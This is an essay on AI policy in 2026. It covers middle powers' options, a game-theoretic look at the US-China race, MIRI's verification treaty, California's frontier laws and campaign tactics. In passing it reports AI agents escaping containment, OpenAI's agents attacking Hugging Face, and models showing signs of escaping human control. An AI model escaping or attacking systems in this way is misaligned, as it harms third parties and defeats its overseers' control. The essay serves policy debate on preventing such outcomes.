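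In June, after the US government's order had cut off Anthropic's Fable 5 model, Leicht considered a more drastic option, in which middle powers build their own frontier model. They would need one if access to American AI is unreliable and frontier AI is decisive. He estimates the cost at roughly $500 billion over four years, including about $275 billion to $300 billion for chips and data centres. The EU, Canada and Australia would be the most likely founders. The $125 billion a year would be just under 0.5% of their combined GDP, which they could afford if their voters agreed.

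Leicht presents the project as either a plan or a demonstration of why it would never work. Its obvious weakness is that the coalition would have to buy about 3 million chips that Washington could refuse to license. The coalition might eventually win independence, but it would also add another competitor to the race that safety campaigners want to slow down.

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, argues that US allies should use the same assets to bargain for guaranteed access to frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies. In his view, the United States needs their help to stay ahead of China. In return for access, they could host secure data centres, buy shares in AI developers and support American foreign policy. Much of this would also suit developers, who would gain customers and depend less on a single government.

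To enforce the guarantee, Davidson proposes that allies make a credible threat to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead if Washington withholds its models. This is the least convincing part of the plan, because Japan and Taiwan fear China far more than they fear losing access to American models, and the threat could persuade Washington to develop AI even faster. Davidson later goes much further and suggests that allies could demand kill switches on American data centres, so that they could punish a broken promise even after the United States had become much stronger. He also sees a benefit for safety, since middle powers that remained strong might be able to press both superpowers to slow down.

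Brookings wants middle powers to keep enough capacity of their own to refuse a bad deal. They would share computing power, stockpile chips, make sure their software could move between cloud providers, and buy from one another when equipping hospitals, power grids and ports. Buyers there may care more about who controls a system than about its price. Middle powers would still use American suppliers and wouldn't try to match American models. Brookings calls regulation without independent capability "dependence management". A government with an alternative supplier can enforce its laws with less fear of being cut off.

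Brookings thinks a credible effort would need several hundred billion dollars over several years. The EU's programme for large AI computing centres is much smaller, with up to €10 billion in public money and a target of at least €20 billion from investors. Japan's Noetra project plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which American export rules would still cover. Even if these projects succeeded, they would do little in the next year or two to make Californian developers test their models more carefully.

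For a movement concerned with safety, European market access is the best of these tools at present. The Commission can apply it to one company, increase the pressure gradually and stop when the company complies, none of which is easy with chip exports. Campaigners in Europe should press the Commission to finish its cases even if Washington threatens tariffs. Outside Europe, Davidson's bargain is more promising than a treaty, as long as governments ask for more than access. Canada or Japan could require incident reports and outside testing in its next agreement to host a data centre, before the developer has its permits.

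## Would restraint hand the lead to a rival, and can rivals agree?

American legislators who support licensing often hear that China won't wait for them. The argument is that rules bind only the developers who obey them, so each month a careful developer spends seeking approval gives a less careful one a month to catch up. If the most capable AI also brings military and economic dominance, strict rules would give that dominance to whoever refused to accept them, and the dangerous technology would still be built, but by less careful developers.

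Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent takes this view. He told CNBC in November that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Even some people who want to slow down accept part of the argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first.

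Companies put the same pressure on one another. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter signed by AI company employees in July, says that both companies and countries face intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) notes that AI executives often blame China, although their fiercest competition seems to come from one another. National rules can largely solve that part of the problem because they bind all the American companies at once.

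### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game?

A simple game shows the assumptions behind the race argument. Suppose the United States and China each choose either to race or to hold back. A country gains 10 points if it gets ahead and loses 10 if it falls behind. If both race, neither gets ahead. If there is a catastrophe, each country loses 100 points, whoever causes it.

In the low-danger case, the chance of catastrophe is 2% if one country races and 4% if both do. In the high-danger case, the chances are 20% and 25%. A country that races alone therefore expects 8 points (10 − 2) in the low-danger case and −10 points (10 − 20) in the high-danger case. These numbers are only illustrative. Each pair in the table gives the American result first.

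| United States | China | Low danger | High danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Races | Holds back | 8, −12 | −10, −30 |
| Holds back | Races | −12, 8 | −30, −10 |
| Races | Races | −4, −4 | −25, −25 |

When the danger is low, the United States does better by racing whatever China does. If China holds back, the United States gets 8 points by racing instead of 0. If China races, it loses 4 points instead of 12. China faces the same choice, so both race and lose 4 points each, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if they both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so each country can rely little on the other's promise to hold back unless someone can punish a breach.

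When the danger is high, the United States would rather hold back if China does, because it would lose 10 points by winning the race. If China races, the United States loses 30 points by holding back and 25 by racing. This is an assurance game, in which each side would stop if it were sure the other would too. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it is more than one-third confident that its rival will. If the chances of catastrophe were 12% and 14%, it would need to be 80% confident. Inspections could provide that confidence.

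If racing alone carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, the expected harm equals the value of getting ahead. Above that threshold, a country does better to hold back if its rival does too. Someone who thinks a catastrophe would be ten times worse would put the threshold at 1%. If a second racer added more than 10 percentage points of risk, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

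Many researchers' estimates of the danger are high enough to suggest an assurance game. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences. In that survey, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

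However, both countries have to see the danger. If China thinks the danger is low, it will race whatever the United States does, and the United States then does better to race too, even if it is worried. Each country may also think its own lead would be safer than its rival's. Amodei believes that developers who make the right choices can keep the risks "very small". A careful company that believes this could see racing as the responsible choice, and so could its counterpart in China.

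### Which demands would slow a developer?

Disclosure hardly slows a developer, because engineers can keep training the next model while colleagues write the reports. Audits can also run alongside development. Security standards are more burdensome, but they protect a lead, since a rival that steals a model's parameters can catch up almost immediately. People who worry mainly about China therefore have especially good reason to support them.

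Testing before release can delay sales by weeks, but the company can use the model for its own research in the meantime unless the rule covers internal use. The US government has already imposed such delays. June's export-control order kept Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable for several weeks, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, Fortune (2026) reported. Both companies were still at the frontier in November.

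The race argument is much stronger against rules that limit research. How much such rules would matter depends on the size of the American lead. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Scher and colleagues put the gap at around six months in 2025. Comparing public models may understate the gap, because American developers have stronger models that they haven't released, although Chinese developers may have unreleased models too.

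Amodei's company, Anthropic, delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and its alignment work, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in such a close race. But *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because most of the work that leads to better models continued. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

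The delay therefore barely reduced Anthropic's lead, but it also gave the rest of the world almost no extra time to prepare. It may still have been worthwhile if the company used the six weeks to make its models harder to steal.

Amodei also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. The table compares these measures with a six-month lead, assuming China doesn't slow down. The last row uses Larsen and Dean's estimate for their proposed cap on research computing power.

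| Measure | Estimated delay | What it delays | Share of a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities | Under 2% |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research | 8% |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research | 33% |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | About 1 year | An explosive acceleration of AI progress | 200% |

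The first three estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, and Lifland stresses that the waiting-period estimates are very uncertain. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and estimated that a 14-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 37 days. During the wait, a company would keep doing research with its previous model, which is only slightly worse. In September, Amodei (2026) hoped in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing might gain an extra year or two, which is much longer than either delay.

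The United States could therefore adopt most of the demands, and even a short waiting period, without giving up its lead. A restriction that delayed US development by a year would use up the whole lead unless China slowed down too. Losing even a little of the lead could matter if automated research accelerated sharply, because a few months' head start might then become a large advantage.

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research only as fast as needed to avoid losing. This plan treats the race as an assurance game unless China shows otherwise. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the world needs "predictable,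 verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than ad hoc decisions by individual companies.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have put very little in writing. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that officials held their first AI dialogue of the Trump administration in September 2026. President Xi then visited Washington, and China published a list of eight outcomes. The list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a China-US AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and an agreement to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Amodei applauds the same channel, citing a White House fact sheet.

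The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an escaped American agent attacked a Chinese power company, for example, Washington could explain that nobody had ordered the attack. But the published commitment doesn't define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. An American developer also might not know about an escape in time, as OpenAI showed in July.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the two sides described the meeting differently. China's written account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying the two countries should coordinate on AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It presents this as Xi's view, not as a joint commitment, and doesn't mention the dialogue or the incident channel.

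In spoken remarks, Trump said that the two leaders agreed some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but he gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The same day, he told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting that the United States opposed global rules on AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

Bessent said on television the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military AI. He described the agreement as covering "any military decisions" in one clause and only "major military actions" in the next. The first is a much broader commitment, since an army makes thousands of minor decisions a day. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that China's account of the meeting doesn't mention military AI and that neither side has explained how the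 understanding would work. By contrast, when President Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, the White House put it in writing.

Neither Washington nor Beijing has offered to slow down. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president, while a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering" (*Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026)). Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Beijing could reasonably conclude from this that Washington wants to stay ahead, whatever it says about safety. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

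### How China sees the danger

Many Chinese commentators suspect that American calls for restraint are meant to hold China back. Thorbecke reported in September that a social media account linked to the state broadcaster had warned that safety talks could become another attempt at containment. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic called for a slowdown or pause in June, days after it had reportedly filed to go public. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks Americans were debating, and said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" (Thorbecke, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, 2026).

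Other Chinese statements suggest real concern. In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for loss-of-control risks, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

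An essay can show what ideas the leadership is willing to have discussed, though it doesn't commit the government to anything. If China's leaders believe those ideas, the race looks more like an assurance game, in which a verified agreement could work, but if they share Xu's view, it looks more like a prisoner's dilemma.

China also restricts its own developers, so regulating American companies wouldn't leave them competing with wholly unregulated Chinese ones. Since 2023 China has required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment, which deals largely with political content. On 3 November its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). How far these planned measures would restrain a frontier developer will depend on their text.

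### MIRI's proposed agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. The agreement they propose would stop progress towards superintelligence until researchers knew how to build it safely, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead an executive council, a technical body would run the inspections, and other countries would join over time. People could keep using existing AI models.

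The agreement would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Under these rules, GPT-3 (2020) would have needed approval, and DeepSeek-V3 (2024) would have been banned.

To enforce these limits, governments would first have to find the world's AI chips. Owners would have to report them, and intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would look for unreported chips using sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites. New chips should be easier to track because few factories make them. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. At 10^15 operations a second each, 16 chips would take about a week to reach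 10^22 operations and about two years to reach 10^24.

Inspectors would check whether the chips were running an existing model or training a new one. They would need continuing physical access at first because remote checks aren't reliable enough. Tamper-resistant devices built into chips might later replace some visits. Inspectors would also check that developers used only permitted methods during approved training runs, since an unfamiliar algorithm would suggest secret research. Scher and colleagues admit this much access could leak sensitive information.

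The agreement would also ban research that moves AI towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people could do such work, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Specialised systems such as self-driving cars would be exempt.

If a country broke the rules, the others would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions. They could then escalate to "other means at their disposal to disrupt, slow, or impede ASI development", wording that could cover sabotage or military strikes. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and they could face the same escalation if they tried to build superintelligence.

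Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for any of this. The Internet Governance Project (2026) considers this lack of will the main obstacle to such proposals, because governments may know how to verify an agreement and still refuse to give up an advantage. MIRI proposes starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions as support grows. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing would fit that approach, though it falls far short of putting inspectors in data centres.

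### What nuclear arms control can teach

In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that superintelligence might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities to check compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the treaty, most countries agreed not to have nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear technology. Five nuclear powers kept their weapons and promised to work towards disarmament. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

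An AI treaty designed the same way would do little about the race between the United States and China, because both would presumably keep their frontier models. The IAEA also can't force a country to comply. It reports violations to the UN Security Council, where both countries have a veto.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that the agreement it proposes is more like a wartime alliance, because it would bind the superpowers themselves and aim to stop anyone from creating the danger. It cites Britain's alliance with the Soviet Union against Germany, and the Chinese Nationalists and Communists who suspended their civil war to fight Japan.

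These cases show that bitter enemies can cooperate, but also suggest that they may do so late. Talks on an alliance between Britain, France and the Soviet Union failed in 1939, and the Soviets joined Britain only after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. MIRI concedes that the threat from AI is less clear than that of a hostile army. If governments wait for an AI disaster as obvious as an invasion, an agreement may come too late to help.

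Soviet-American arms treaties are a more useful model for verification. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, each country stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. Governments could monitor chip factories in a similar way. But unlike a missile, a chip can be switched within a day from processing customers' questions to training a forbidden model. Inspectors would have to know how chips were being used, often inside a private company with trade secrets to protect.

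Arms control agreements can also fail badly. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme after signing it. Iraq was under IAEA inspection in the 1980s but hid much of its nuclear weapons work at undeclared sites, and inspectors discovered the extent of it only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then sought more access to undeclared sites. MIRI's draft would provide such access from the start.

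### Hidden sites, better algorithms and force

A small breach of the training limit would be easy to hide. About 116 chips, each running at 10^15 operations a second for 100 days, could reach 10^24 operations while using roughly as much electricity as a supermarket. A run of 10^26 operations in the same time would need about 11,600 chips and some 16 megawatts, which is much harder to hide. Scher and colleagues reply that governments must therefore find existing chips as well as track new ones. The Megaspeed case shows how hard that can be. However, a secret run just above the limit would not be very dangerous today, because the world already has models of that size.

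That could change as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability level falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, one chip could do work that now takes 16 within about two and a half years, and governments would eventually have to monitor home computers. A single invention can also reduce the requirement suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by an estimated factor of seven.

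The research ban is MIRI's answer to this objection, and the agreement probably couldn't last long without it. But the ban is the hardest part to enforce, because a researcher can work out a better algorithm on paper and share it in a short message, leaving no chips for inspectors to count. Testing the algorithm on a large model would still require chips, so inspectors would have another chance to catch the violation.

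AI systems that do research make an agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that governments should act before AI could substantially automate its own development, because they would otherwise have to control the use of existing models as well as training. METR's October 2026 study of Anthropic suggests that AI may be close to that point or already past it. Inspectors might therefore have to check what existing models are working on, which would be far more intrusive than checking whether a chip is training a new one.

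Civil-liberties groups could reasonably object to a treaty that tracks researchers and computers. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, and suggest limiting them, sharing control among several countries and making their use transparent. They also argue that a race threatens freedom more than the treaty does, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This argument is serious, but it will persuade only people who think superintelligence is fairly close.

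Force could also backfire. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that the attack pushed Iraq into a more determined, secret effort to build a bomb. A military strike on the United States or China could start a nuclear war. If either country broke the agreement, the other's most believable threat would be to resume its own AI development.

That threat works only if inspectors discover the breach early enough for the other country to catch up. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving AI chips in place makes a quick breach easier, and say that dismantling the chips and their supply chain might stretch the time a breach takes to a decade or more. They chose to leave the chips in place because this would let people keep using existing AI and be easier for governments to accept.

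## Should a movement ask for modest rules first?

MIRI would start with transparency measures and work up to its full agreement. Some people campaigning for national laws also want modest rules first, while others would demand a pause or a ban now. Another group thinks the movement should fight the companies' power instead.

### The disagreement

Incrementalists expect a modest law to make a stronger one easier to pass, because it gives a government office experience of how developers work, produces evidence, and gets legislators used to voting for AI rules. California wrote SB 53 with later laws in mind, acknowledging in its findings that smaller companies' models might one day pose a catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

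Supporters of a pause think starting with modest rules takes too long and may backfire. Legislators have limited time for any one subject, and after passing one AI law they may treat the problem as solved while models become more dangerous. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

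The Sanders-Casar bill would pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for anyone who broke the ban. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, points out that OpenAI and Meta both said in 2025 that they would stop development if they could not make it safe, and argues that neither has taken meaningful steps to honour that commitment.

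The definition of superintelligence in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* needs work. It includes any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, and a lawyer could argue that some models already on sale do that. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats will control the next Congress, but Trump could still veto the bill.

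The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, calls this "a fight about power, not progress". It thinks warnings about extinction are remote from most people's lives. It wants campaigners to start with what people already experience, such as data centres, software that sets wages and prices, and cuts to public services in the name of AI. November's data centre votes suggest it was right about what would mobilise people.

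Sanders also has a bill in this spirit. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* describes a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies, which would give a public commission enough votes to block harmful decisions. But public ownership doesn't by itself make a model safe, and a government that owned half of OpenAI would lose money whenever it delayed a release.

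### What California gave up

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. Before starting to train a model, a developer would have needed a way to shut it down completely, according to Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous. Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations and applies most of its duties to even fewer companies. That objection therefore can't fully explain the veto. SB 53 also required much less of the companies it covered, as the table shows. The last column gives the recommendations Newsom's administration published in November 2026.

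| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Recommendations of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | Reasonable care | Each developer sets its own | The state sets a minimum |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit | None required | Testing throughout training, development and deployment |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to do it | No requirement | Developers must be able to do it, and the state can order it |
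| Incidents to report | Included a model acting without a user's request, if this raised the risk of catastrophe | Mostly those that have already caused serious harm | A wider range |

Some of SB 53's gaps date from its last few weeks in the legislature. As concessions to the bill's opponents, legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and required some kinds of incident to be reported only if they cause actual harm (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Because of the last change, OpenAI didn't have to report it when its agents attacked Hugging Face ten months later. SB 1047's definition of a reportable incident would probably have covered the attack.

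In return, California got a law that let The Midas Project compare OpenAI's conduct with a published framework, protected some whistleblowers, and gave New York and Illinois a model to copy. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes Governor Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". But the realistic alternative in 2025 was probably a second veto, which would have left the state with no frontier law when the agents escaped.

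### Did the small win lead to bigger ones?

Evidence from other states is mixed. Illinois went further than California, but New York cut back its own law to match California's. In 2026 Newsom also signed SB 813, which sets up a system of independent organisations to assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. SB 813 was introduced months before SB 53 passed, so it doesn't show that SB 53 led to stronger laws.

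The clearest change came on 18 September 2026, when Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend tougher rules, including some from the bill vetoed in 2024. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) links the order to public alarm about escaped agents and to a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month, warning that AI could "kill all humans". The midterms were more than six weeks away, but Newsom is a likely presidential candidate for 2028, and Cappelletti reports that other contenders were also hurrying to publish AI plans.

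In their answer, the agencies went further than SB 1047. They want the state to be able to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

Incidents and resignations seem to have created the demand for stronger rules, but much of the content came from earlier bills. SB 1047 had already included outside audits and the shutdown requirement. Because of SB 53, the state already had safety frameworks that an assessor could verify and an office that could receive more kinds of incident report. The federal government had no such law to amend after the same incidents and produced a voluntary accord, though Trump's opposition to regulation explains much of the difference.

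California returned to the subject within a year, which is also evidence against the claim that modest laws use up political attention. Congress might not return to it so soon. ARI points out that California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year, while updating a federal law can take years even when most people agree on the change. Hashim fears that a weak federal bill such as Anthropic's draft could "slam" the policy window shut. A modest state law is therefore a much safer first step than a modest federal one, especially if the federal law would stop states from going further.

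### Do radicals help moderates?

A proposed ban might help even if it never passes, by making licensing look moderate. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this idea, known as the radical flank effect, in two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants who read about the animal rights or climate movement were more supportive of a moderate faction when the movement also had a radical one, because the moderates seemed less extreme by comparison. However, this effect came only from radical tactics, such as destroying property, and not from radical demands. Sanders and PauseAI make radical demands but mostly use conventional tactics, so the experiments give little reason to expect them to increase support for licensing.

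A study of a real protest found a similar but small effect. In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after, and support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The study had no comparison group, so something else could have caused the rise. In other experiments by Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, however, extreme tactics such as blocking traffic reduced support for the movement that used them.

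These studies measured public opinion rather than legislators' votes. Most Americans already support safety standards for AI, so raising support by two or three points would hardly matter, while a single act of sabotage would let developers portray their critics as dangerous.

Psychologists have tested the order of requests more directly. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly road-safety sign on their lawns. Only 17% agreed when this was the first request, compared with 76% of those who had already accepted a small sign on the same subject. But in 1975 Robert Cialdini and colleagues succeeded by starting with the larger request. They asked students to spend two years as volunteer counsellors to young offenders. After the students refused, half agreed to take some of the offenders to the zoo, compared with 17% of those who heard only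 the smaller request. Both orders can work on one person within a few weeks, but a legislator will hear from many lobbyists between the first request and the second.

### Lessons from nuclear weapons and the ozone layer

The nuclear freeze campaign is probably the closest precedent for a movement with one bold demand. In 1980 the researcher Randall Forsberg called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Up to a million people rallied in New York in June 1982, and in November voters approved the freeze in eight of the nine states that voted on it. The House passed a freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 to 149. But the resolution was not binding, and later that month the House released money for a new nuclear missile. In 1984 President Reagan won 49 states against an opponent who supported the freeze.

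The campaign never won a freeze, but Reagan signed the 1987 missile treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, which Sanders cites as proof that rivals can agree. Historians still argue about how much the movement contributed, since Gorbachev's rise to power also mattered a great deal. Large majorities and successful ballot measures didn't change what Congress funded, which is discouraging for AI campaigners. An AI pause would also be harder to negotiate, because a country that was behind when the pause began would stay behind, whereas a freeze would have left both superpowers with enough weapons to deter each other.

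An earlier nuclear campaign supports the warning about settling for too little. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere but not underground. The public had worried mainly about fallout, and the protest movement shrank once fallout declined, although the Vietnam War also drew activists away. Most nuclear tests in history took place after that treaty. A comprehensive ban didn't open for signature until 1996 and still isn't in force. An AI law that only stopped agents from escaping onto the internet could have a similar effect, because the public would see fewer incidents while automated AI research continued inside AI companies.

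The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is a better example for incrementalists. Rich countries first agreed to halve their use of CFCs, the main chemicals destroying the ozone layer. Three years later they agreed to phase the chemicals out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. The protocol required regular scientific reviews and let governments tighten its limits without negotiating a new treaty. Companies had also developed substitutes, which made the tighter limits affordable. AI developers have no such substitute for a dangerous model, but a law can copy both the reviews and the power to tighten limits, though SB 53 includes only the reviews.

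### Routes outside the legislature

On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing or deploying new AI models. The groups accuse the companies of breaking California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property such as computer systems (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

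The groups also say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. A private group can sue under that law only if it has lost money or property, and in 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted diverted resources as that kind of loss.

A judge is unlikely to halt a whole industry over harms that mostly haven't happened yet, but more likely to order companies to contain models properly during tests. The groups could also learn a lot from discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. American smokers began suing tobacco companies in the 1950s and lost almost every case for four decades. In the 1990s, lawsuits by states produced millions of pages of internal documents and a settlement worth about $206 billion.

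Unions have had quicker results, but on a different problem. *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, describes new laws that forbid employers from relying only on AI when they fire or discipline someone, and require them to disclose when AI has caused a mass layoff. Hollywood's screenwriters won limits on studios' use of AI in 2023 after a 148-day strike. These rules cover how employers use AI and do not affect how developers train new models. Unions are valuable to a safety campaign mostly because they already have members, money and lobbyists.

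Developers' employees have more direct power because they are hard to replace. In 2018 about 4,000 Google workers signed a letter against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in 2025. Employees don't always push for caution. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 staff threatened to leave after its board dismissed Sam Altman, who returned within days.

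Some employees now want much stricter rules. Cappelletti names two supporters of Sanders's bill, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI and Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind. Staff who stay after speaking out can speak out again, whereas a researcher who resigns gets a lot of attention once and loses access to the company.

Local votes can delay data centres. AI Now cites the Netherlands and Chile, where community campaigns led to pauses in construction. But developers can often build elsewhere. A Californian city can't regulate frontier models, because SB 53 overrides local rules on them. A statewide ballot initiative could, but the next regular chance to pass one is in November 2028. In April, Axios' *California cements its role as the national testing ground for AI rules* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were also promoting bills and ballot initiatives, often with online safety groups.

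### How long a law takes

The table shows how long several frontier laws took, or would take, from first proposal to enforcement.

| Law | First proposed | Enforceable from | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
| SB 53, counting from SB 1047 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 23 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 |
| SAFE AI Act, if Congress passes it in March 2027 | November 2026 | September 2028 | 22 |
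| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2026 | 64 |

AI moves much faster than legislation. Only seven months passed between the first model to beat AISI's weakly defended network and one that beat its hardest network every time. If that pace continued, a law that takes 22 months would leave time for about three more such advances.

Slow legislation is a problem for incrementalists who would wait to see how one law works before starting on the next. If each law took 22 months, passing two in a row would take until the summer of 2030, even starting now. Supporters of a ban also have a problem, because a bill that fails for several years doesn't delay anything in that time. A movement can avoid both problems by asking now for rules that could start within weeks, such as wider incident reporting and notice of new internal models, while it drafts complete proposals for licensing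 and emergency powers.

Having a draft ready matters most after a disaster. Reformers brought Congress a bill to strengthen American drug regulation in 1933, but it stalled for years. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and by the following June the United States had a law requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe. Bad ideas can become law the same way. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, with surveillance powers that officials had wanted for years. After an AI disaster, developers and security agencies will have drafts ready too, so a movement's bill should already include the appeals, expiry dates and limits on political use that hurried legislators may leave out.

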